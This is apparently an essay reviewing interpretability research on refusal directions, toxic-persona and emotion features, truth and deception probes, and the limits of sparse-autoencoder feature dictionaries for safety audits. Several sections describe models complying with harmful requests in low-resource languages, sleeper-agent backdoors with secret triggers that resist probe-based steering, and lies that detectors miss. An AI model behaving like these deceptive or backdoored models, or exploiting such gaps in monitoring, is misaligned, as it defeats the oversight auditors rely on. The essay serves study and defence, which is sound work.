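If a model represents harm and refusal separately, one could transfer between languages better than the other. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated requests into 13 languages and found that the refusal directions for different languages were roughly parallel. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai influenced refusal in all the other languages. But the models distinguished harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. In Yoruba, three models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests.

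Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few digital resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen 2.5 14B. Steering along the English refusal direction reduced compliance with harmful requests in all three:

| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after | Separation of harmful and harmless requests |
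|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.065 |

The last column is the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap. English scored 0.356.

Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. The method finds a refusal direction by comparing requests the model refuses with requests it accepts, and the model refuses very little in Tajik, so the failure of the Tajik direction doesn't show that the model has a different way of refusing in that language. The partial success of the English direction suggests that the refusal mechanism is available in these languages but that harmful requests rarely trigger it. The model seems to share the ability to refuse across languages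 more widely than the ability to recognise harmful requests.

### Bad behaviour and bad characters

A model's own harmful behaviours can also have a common source. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the team called emergent misalignment. This result would be surprising if every kind of bad behaviour had its own separate representation.

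Researchers at OpenAI investigated the effect later that year in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on several kinds of bad advice. They called the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". Strengthening it produced misaligned answers, and weakening it made them less common. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several features for sarcasm also contributed, so even here the model used a mixture of features.

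The toxic persona feature appears to represent a kind of speaker. This explains why one feature affects so many kinds of behaviour, because a villain may write insecure code as readily as give bad medical advice. The feature is a shared cause of these behaviours rather than a component of the concepts. Neither "insecure code" nor "bad medical advice" implies a villain, since a careless person can produce either.

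Anthropic's work on persona vectors, also from 2025, started from named traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Runjin Chen and colleagues gave an automated system a description of each trait, and the system wrote instructions to show the trait and instructions to avoid it. The difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of responses gave a direction for the trait. When fine-tuning moved a model along one of these directions, the corresponding behaviour usually became more common. Training data meant to produce one trait often increased others as well, which again suggests that the traits share a source.

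Shone and Dunlap looked for that source in individual neurons by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. The models had been trained to show emergent misalignment, to behave differently when given a secret trigger, or to pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Shone and Dunlap concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had learned in their original training, and an auditor could use these neurons to find the hidden behaviour. This is evidence that models assemble new behaviour from existing parts. However, the models were built for such experiments, and narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does.

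Steering can also change a model's character without showing much about how the model represents character. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, lists the results of pushing each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down while asking the model, "Who are you?" In about 4% of replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron made it say that it was a smallpox virus. That neuron may well be related to smallpox, but the reply doesn't show that smallpox is part of the model's concept of itself. A strong enough push can insert a concept where it doesn't normally belong, so a change in behaviour isn't enough to identify the parts of a concept.

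### Emotions and the scale from bad to good

The most obvious part that emotion concepts might share is the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant, which recurs in human ratings and vocabularies. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for this contrast in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions.

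The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the team changed only the dose, from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the late layers.

The team then looked for the axes along which the 171 vectors differ most. The first axis runs roughly from fear to joy and accounts for 26% of the variance. For 45 emotions that people had also rated in an earlier study, positions on this axis had a correlation of 0.81 with pleasantness ratings. The second axis accounts for 15% of the variance, and its correlation with ratings of bodily arousal was 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because they expect even simple word vectors to show a similar structure.

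Austin Kozlowski and colleagues reported such a structure in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025). They studied the vectors that language models assign to tokens before processing any context. They defined scales by pairs of opposites, such as kind and cruel, and found that words' positions on these scales correlated highly with human ratings. The scales largely reduced to three dimensions, much as the ratings in Osgood's semantic differential did. Moving a word along one scale also moved it along the others, in proportion to their cosine similarity with the first.

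These overlaps could mean that the scales share a part, but they don't have to. Suppose *e*, *a* and *b* are perpendicular and of equal length, with *e* standing for evaluation. If one scale is *e* + *a* and another is *e* + *b*, their cosine similarity is 0.5. Two indivisible directions 60 degrees apart have the same cosine similarity and produce the same side effects. The main axes of the emotion vectors also only summarize how the vectors differ, and the first two leave 59% of the variance unexplained.

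Experiments on the model's choices are better evidence that evaluation matters. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain would raise an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%. But the team steered with whole emotion vectors, so the experiment doesn't show what the pleasant–unpleasant axis would do by itself.

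Two other results look more like the reuse of shared parts. When a user wrote about not feeling an emotion, its vector was active in the early layers but fell almost to zero in the late ones, so the model had combined the emotion with the negation. The model also uses the same emotion vector for different people, and a separate process connects it to the right person. If a text described one person as calm and another as angry, a later reference to the first person reactivated the "calm" vector. NSM linguists use FEEL in a similar way, with SOMEONE in a separate grammatical role.

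*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that human emotions don't have uniform signatures in the brain, so Claude's consistent vectors are an imperfect match for them. The consistency may partly come from the method, since averaging 1,200 stories yields one vector for sadness even if the model represents several kinds of sadness. The paper also finds only mixed evidence that the vectors do what emotions do in animals, such as redirecting attention and changing the speed of decisions. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves say their results don't imply that Claude feels anything.

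### False, disbelieved or meant to mislead

In Coleman and Kay's analysis, lying combines falsity, disbelief and an intention to deceive. A model could represent all three separately for a character in a story. For the model's own statements, however, falsity and disbelief are hard to separate using its activations. If the model has learned a false claim as a fact, its activations may not mark the claim as false.

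Researchers have mostly studied simple statements that a model is likely to know are true or false. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions that separate the true ones from the false ones. Lennart Bürger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction can fail when statements contain "not", and proposed two. In a simplified version of their model, the activation for a statement is

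$$x = x_0 + t\,g + t\,p\,s$$

where *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for a positive statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction *g* represents truth in general, while *s* reverses under negation.

A probe trained only on positive statements learns the mixture *g* + *s*. If *g* and *s* are perpendicular and equally long, the probe's reading for a negated statement, apart from a constant, is

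$$(g + s) \cdot (t\,g - t\,s) = t\,(\lVert g \rVert^2 - \lVert s \rVert^2) = 0$$

so it can't tell whether "Paris is not in France" is true. It would seem to have found the concept of truth until someone tested it on a negation.

Other probes look for deception. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained them on answers that a model had been instructed to make honest or dishonest. The probes detected most deceptive answers in more realistic scenarios, such as one in which the model hides insider trading. But the deceptive answers there were usually also false and at odds with what the model had been told, so the results don't show whether the probes detected the deception, the falsehood or the contradiction. *Liars' Bench*, published later that year, collected different kinds of lies and found that existing detectors consistently missed some kinds, especially where the conversation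 alone doesn't show that the model lied.

A feature for falsity should respond to mistakes, which are false but not meant to mislead. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* searched its dictionary for features that mark invented answers and found none. The paper acknowledges that the dictionary explained only about half of the variance, so the information could be in the rest.

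Even a very accurate detector may be tracking only a correlate of the behaviour it detects. In 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes could identify when "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave in response to a secret trigger, were about to misbehave. The researchers built the probes from the model's activations for short questions and answers about whether it was doing something dangerous. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off the hidden behaviour in 16 such models by steering along a direction built from the same kind of questions. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. At least in these models, the direction built from questions apparently captured a sign of the behaviour rather than its cause.

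### Where learned features fell short

If harmful intent were one of the basic units in a feature dictionary, a single entry should be enough to detect it. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). A linear probe trained directly on the activations detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even when users disguised their requests in ways absent from the training data. The best single dictionary entry did badly even on requests like those in the training data. Combinations of about 20 entries did well on such requests but clearly worse than the probe on the disguised ones. Training the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap between the dictionary and the probe.

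The activations therefore contained the information, but the dictionary did not represent harmful intent as one entry or as a small sum that worked in new situations. The 20 entries were only useful correlates of it. Absorption could explain this if entries for particular crimes had taken over parts of a general feature for harmful intent. The missing information could also be in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

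Shone and Dunlap found a similar weakness in neurons. Neurons chosen with the help of their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods, so the best units for changing a behaviour aren't necessarily the best for detecting it.

Trained probes can fail too. Sofroniew and colleagues trained one to recognise which of 15 emotions a speaker felt, even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. On new examples from the same kinds of dialogue, the probe's accuracy was between 71% and 83% in four of the five conditions and 39% in the fifth. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little discernible emotional content, so the team concluded that it had probably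 learned peculiarities of the training dialogues.

### Telling a part from a correlate

Many of the shared elements found so far appear to be causes or signs of a concept rather than parts of its meaning. Harm is a reason to refuse, but a chatbot can also refuse a harmless request that is too vague. Chatbots often apologize when they refuse, but they can refuse without apologizing. The emotion vectors are better candidates for reusable parts because the model combines them with negation and with different people.

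Neither probing nor steering, the usual tests, can settle whether models build safety-relevant concepts from shared parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Steering shows causation, but it can work through later layers or insert an unrelated concept, as with the smallpox virus.

Coleman and Kay's stories suggest a stricter experiment. Researchers could write many stories for each of the eight combinations of falsity, disbelief and intent to deceive, while varying the topic and the wording. If the model builds the concept of lying by adding three parts, its average activations should satisfy equations such as

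$$\bar{x}_{\text{all three}} = \bar{x}_{\text{false, disbelieved}} + \bar{x}_{\text{intent only}} - \bar{x}_{\text{none}}$$

A large difference between the two sides would mean that a full lie involves something more than the sum of its elements.

The researchers would then steer along the direction for one element, such as disbelief, and ask separate questions with neutral answers. If disbelief is part of the concept, steering should change the answers to "Did she believe it?" and "Did she lie?" but not to "Was it true?" Steering along a correlate such as nervousness might also change the answer about lying, because nervous people seem more likely to lie. To rule this out, the stories could state what the speaker believed and wanted. Steering along nervousness should then no longer change the answer about lying, since nervousness was only a clue to those facts, but changing the model's representation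 of her belief still should.

A reusable part should also work outside the concept in which researchers found it. People say things they don't believe when they are being sarcastic, acting in a play or bluffing at cards. If the direction for disbelief is reusable, the one computed from stories about lies should also work in stories about sarcasm, acting and bluffing, without making the model label an actor as a liar.

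## Can a list of features ever be shown complete?

A few features for harm, refusal or deception can reveal a good deal about a model, but interpretability researchers originally hoped to find all of its features so they could check that none were dangerous. Wierzbicka believes that the linguists' list of 65 primes is complete. Nobody claims this about a feature dictionary, and it isn't obvious what evidence would justify the claim.

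### From a list to a guarantee

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wanted researchers to be able to say that "a model will never lie" or never manipulate people. Ordinary testing can't establish such a claim, because it measures behaviour on a sample of inputs, while "never" covers every input, including ones nobody has thought of. A complete set of features would give researchers a finite list to check instead. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative.

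Even a complete list would be only a first step. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) points out that a model has to represent bad behaviour to represent the world, for instance to follow the plot of a novel. An auditor should therefore expect to find features for deception, and would have to show that they play no part in the model's own answers, which requires a complete account of how features affect one another.

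In his 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind doubts that such a list would include everything a model knows. The hypothesis is that a model represents everything as directions, each with a meaning people can understand in isolation. Smith accepts that many directions fit this description, but argues that some knowledge may be tacit, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might move knights correctly because of many separate habits, without representing the rule for knights anywhere. Similarly, bacteria behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that goal.

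A chatbot could likewise mislead people through a collection of habits, none of which would look like deception on a list of features. This is only a possibility. Smith's clearest example is the chess program AlphaZero, which may prefer a move because a long search through later positions favored it, and Smith would be surprised to find such a search inside a language model. The experiments on refusal and the toxic persona also show that particular directions control some safety-relevant behavior, but a list of directions can't show that they control all of it.

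### Finding one feature and ruling out the rest

Smith distinguishes existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees. Researchers can show that a model has a feature for deception by finding one and giving good evidence about what it does, however many other features they have missed. But to show that the model has no such feature, they need to know that their search would have found it.

Templeton and colleagues made claims of the first kind about Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They found features related to lying, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned that knowing about lies is different from telling them.

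How much a failed search proves depends on how often the search succeeds. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model represents some dangerous concept, and the search finds 60% of the concepts a model has. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.29$$

To bring it down to 1%, the search would have to find about 99% of the model's concepts.

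A dictionary can also represent a concept that has no entry of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which can be identified by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York state. An auditor would therefore have to consider combinations as well as single entries, and twelve million working entries form about 72 trillion pairs.

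### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues also tested how completely their dictionaries covered particular topics. They gave Claude a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the last token, and had Claude describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists" was too general to count, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" was just specific enough.

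Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them. But the largest dictionary trained on the model, with 34 million entries, had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. "Scaling Monosemanticity" concluded that the model has many more features than the dictionary does.

To find out which concepts were missing, they looked up 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Names that were common in the training text usually had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of an entry was slightly below one divided by the number of working entries:

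| Dictionary | Entries never active | Working entries | Even chance of an entry at roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once per million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | once per 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion working entries to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The team thought its list of features was probably "orders of magnitude short" of complete, and that finding every feature in every layer would take far more computing power than training the model did. A secret trigger for bad behaviour could be much rarer than any borough, and might not occur in the dictionary's training text.

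One weakness of the borough test, as Smith points out, is that it assumes a model must have a separate feature for each fact it can recall. If Claude represents some boroughs tacitly or as combinations of features, a larger dictionary that lists them separately wouldn't be any more faithful to the model. A dictionary with one entry for every activation in its training data would reconstruct that data perfectly but explain nothing. Smith compares such a dictionary to the number system of Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name.

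*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* is more optimistic about large dictionaries. It assumes that activations really are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, and proves that, under certain conditions, larger and larger dictionaries recover more and more of them, starting with the most common. Suppose a dictionary has room for *m* features, and $p_i$ is the share of texts in which the *i*-th most common feature is active. The dictionary is guaranteed to recover that feature if

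$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

for some constant *C*. In other words, the feature must be common enough compared with all the features that don't fit, taken together. The intuition is that a merged entry for "sidewalk and tree" saves space until a tree appears without a sidewalk, and the dictionary then needs another entry to subtract the sidewalk.

The theory did fairly well in tests on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the entries in 4,096-entry dictionaries had a counterpart in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Some broad features that split in medium-sized dictionaries reappeared in larger ones. This is good evidence that larger dictionaries don't just split concepts ever more finely. But the theorem guarantees only the common features, and the total number of features is unknown, so the theorem can't show that a dictionary is complete.

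### What the dictionary leaves over

Another way to look for missing features is to study the reconstruction error, which researchers call dark matter. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested how much of this error a linear formula could predict from the original activation.

If a dictionary contains the direction (1, 0) but lacks (0, 1), it reconstructs (3, 4) as (3, 0) and (2, 5) as (2, 0), leaving remainders of (0, 4) and (0, 5). A linear formula that copies the second number of the original vector predicts both remainders exactly, because the dictionary always misses the same direction. A remainder that no linear formula can predict needs an explanation other than a consistently missing direction.

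In dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, linear formulas predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the remainder, so the dictionaries seem to miss whole directions. The predictable part shrank as the dictionaries grew, but in the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed about the same for a given number of active entries. Engels and colleagues expect this to continue in even larger dictionaries, though they haven't shown it. Larger and smaller dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

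Leaving out the unpredictable part worsened the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise. But a new dictionary trained only on this part reconstructed it poorly and had features that were harder to interpret, so it probably contains fewer ordinary features left to find. Engels and colleagues reduced the unpredictable part slightly with a better search for the active entries, and somewhat more with information from dictionaries for earlier layers.

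Training a dictionary on a single subject also helps. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B only on clinical text. On such text, they left a smaller remainder than general dictionaries did, and less of it was linearly predictable. General dictionaries apparently miss medical directions that a specialised one has room for.

The usual figure for variance explained can hide most of what a dictionary misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along the dominant direction, which is easy to reconstruct. In the rest of the space, where the model represents content, the dictionaries left 33% of the variance unexplained, roughly 890 times as much as the usual figure suggests. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also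 warns that published figures for "dark matter" measure several different things and aren't interchangeable.

A small unexplained remainder also doesn't show that a dictionary contains the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each dictionary as many entries as there were features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common.

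The features in this experiment occurred independently and outnumbered the dimensions 32 to 1, so the figures may not apply to real models. But the experiment, the tests on Claude, and the theorem about common features all indicate that dictionaries are least complete where concepts are rare.

### Do the objections to primes apply to features?

Failing to split a feature with a second-level dictionary doesn't prove that it is indivisible, just as linguists' failure to paraphrase a prime doesn't prove that the prime is. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. The answer matters to an auditor because compounds are more numerous than their parts and individually rarer, which makes them the hardest entries to find. A list of compounds could still be complete, but it would be much easier to show that a short list of parts was.

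The part of "blue" that no explication can express corresponds to the reconstruction error. The objection is easier to test for features than for words. Defenders of the primes can dismiss an omission as knowledge of the world, but interpretability researchers can remove what the features leave out and see whether the model's predictions get worse. They can measure how large this remainder is, but they don't know what it means.

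Critics also accuse NSM linguists of finding an exponent in every language by splitting words into as many senses as they need. Researchers who compare dictionaries have similar freedom, since they can lower the cosine threshold until enough features match. The person judging the descriptions of physicists also had to decide how specific a description had to be. But anyone can change a numerical threshold and see how the result changes. Researchers can also measure how often unrelated features match by chance, as Lim and colleagues did with a random rotation. Linguists have no comparable way to measure how often two unrelated words would seem to share a sense.

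The objection that many other lists would do as well applies almost unchanged to feature dictionaries. Just as an English dictionary has many MinSets, training with different random seeds produces different feature dictionaries that reconstruct activations about equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as the most serious problem for interpretability. If several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence, more precise measurements of the same kind won't decide between them. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

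*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a partial answer. It proves that if a set of features describes every activation exactly, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then any smaller dictionary that is also exact must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once. If real models met these conditions, there would be a principled reason to prefer one dictionary, whereas there is no such reason to prefer one of the MinSets. But every dictionary trained on a real model so far has left part of the activations undescribed.

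A list of features can be complete without being unique, like either set of arrows in the comparison of seeds. But when a list isn't unique, it is harder to claim that a concept is absent, because a concept with no entry in one dictionary may have its own entry in another.

### Good descriptions of random networks

Linguists usually judge their own explications, and language models usually write and score the descriptions of features, so high scores may reflect the procedure rather than the thing described. Neuroscientists demonstrated this kind of error in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis, some regions of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. This happened by chance, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

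In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check by training feature dictionaries on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens had activated the feature.

In the larger models, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models, but in the smallest models they scored lower. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a different random vector, so the network had no consistent input.

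The descriptions of the random networks' features may have been accurate. Those features mostly responded to one token or a few, which a description like "the word 'river'" could cover. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A good score therefore shows that a description correctly identifies when a feature is active, but not that the model learned the feature or uses it. If an auditor measured completeness by counting well-described features, a network that had learned nothing could score well.

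Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the directions at random and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In another, they fixed the encoder. In a third, they let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or more. On Gemma 2 2B, descriptions of features from the third version scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary.

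The third version is less random than it sounds because it leaves considerable room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The fully fixed versions explained only about 60% of the variance, compared with 79% for the partly fixed version and 85% for an ordinary dictionary. The results show that the usual scores are poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right features, but they don't show that ordinary dictionaries are no better than random ones.

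### Experiments that linguists can't do

Interpretability researchers have some advantages over linguists. They can measure the error on any text they like, retrain a dictionary with another seed, compare a model with a copy that has random weights, and change a feature to see how the model's behavior changes. Linguists can't create a language with random meanings to check whether their method would still find primes in it, or remove WANT from a speaker's mind to see which words stop making sense.

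Intervention tests need controls too. Korznikov and colleagues used a test in which a program learns which dictionary entries to copy from, for example, "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The partly fixed dictionary did as well as the ordinary one, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. Dictionaries with entirely random directions scored lower, at 0.57 to 0.62, but still far from zero.

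This is less surprising because the program could choose from more than 70,000 entries. Given enough random directions, some combination of them will produce almost any desired change. The test therefore shows that a dictionary is useful for editing, but not that its individual entries are the model's own units. A claim about a single feature would be more convincing if changing that feature had a specific effect that equally strong changes in many random directions did not have.

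The linguists are better off in one respect, because they can ask a speaker whether a paraphrase sounds right and can examine all 65 primes by hand. Nobody can examine twelve million features by hand, so researchers need automatic descriptions even though they know the scores can mislead.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Dictionaries can be useful without being complete. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that critics have mostly tested them on the wrong tasks. In one comparison, which covered 113 tasks such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers that used dictionary features did no better than classifiers that used the activations directly. In another, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with a feature.

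In all these tasks, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted, so they could collect examples and train a classifier on the activations. A dictionary can only hinder this, because its reconstruction can't contain more information about the text than the activation does. Dictionaries detected harmful intent less well than a trained probe, which fits this explanation.

Dictionaries have done better when the task was to find the concept itself. Researchers have used them to look for concepts that predict which news headlines people click on, or which party a speaker in Congress belongs to. One feature from the speeches responded to complaints that Congress was failing to act. Peng, Movva and colleagues suggest using the same approach to find unexpected biases in a model or misleading correlations in medical data.

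An incomplete dictionary can still support discoveries, because a discovery only claims that something is present. If researchers find signs in a dictionary that a model treats some group of people unfairly, they can test this on new examples, even if a dictionary trained from another seed would have missed it. A safety audit could also use dictionaries to find problems that nobody had thought to look for. But an audit that finds three problems gives no estimate of how many remain, and it is most likely to miss the unknown concepts that are rare.

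### Evidence for a limited claim

Researchers might be able to defend a more modest claim of completeness. For example, they might claim that a dictionary for layer 20 of a particular model has an entry for at least 99% of the medical concepts that occur more than once per million tokens in clinical text. Unlike a claim about all features, this one has a definite scope, and researchers could test it.

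Researchers would first need a random sample of such concepts that the model has demonstrably learned, as Claude had learned the boroughs. If all 300 concepts in a sample had entries, they could be about 95% confident that the dictionary missed no more than 1% of concepts of that kind, because a dictionary that missed 1% would have entries for all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). With a sample of 30, they could only rule out a miss rate above about 10% at the same confidence. They would also have to decide what counts as an entry before looking at the results.

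*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* advises researchers to state the scope of a claim, how much their explanation leaves unexplained, how uncertain they are, and which alternatives they have ruled out. For a dictionary, this would mean repeating the test with several seeds, reporting the error without the dominant direction, and running the same test on randomised copies of the model. If the real model outscored all of 20 randomised copies, the result would be significant at the usual 5% level, since the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 21.

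Researchers could also test whether a dictionary is complete enough for a particular behaviour by running the model on the dictionary's reconstructions alone. If a model that deceives people in some test stops doing so, the reconstructions left out something the deception depends on, and the dictionary is incomplete in an important way. If the deception continues, the dictionary contains enough to produce it on those inputs, though the relevant entries may still be hard to recognise.

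These tests can support a claim about concepts like the ones in the sample. Medical terms and boroughs are easy to sample because people have names for them. A model might also have concepts that no human language has a word for, and researchers can't include those in a sample or estimate how many a dictionary has missed.
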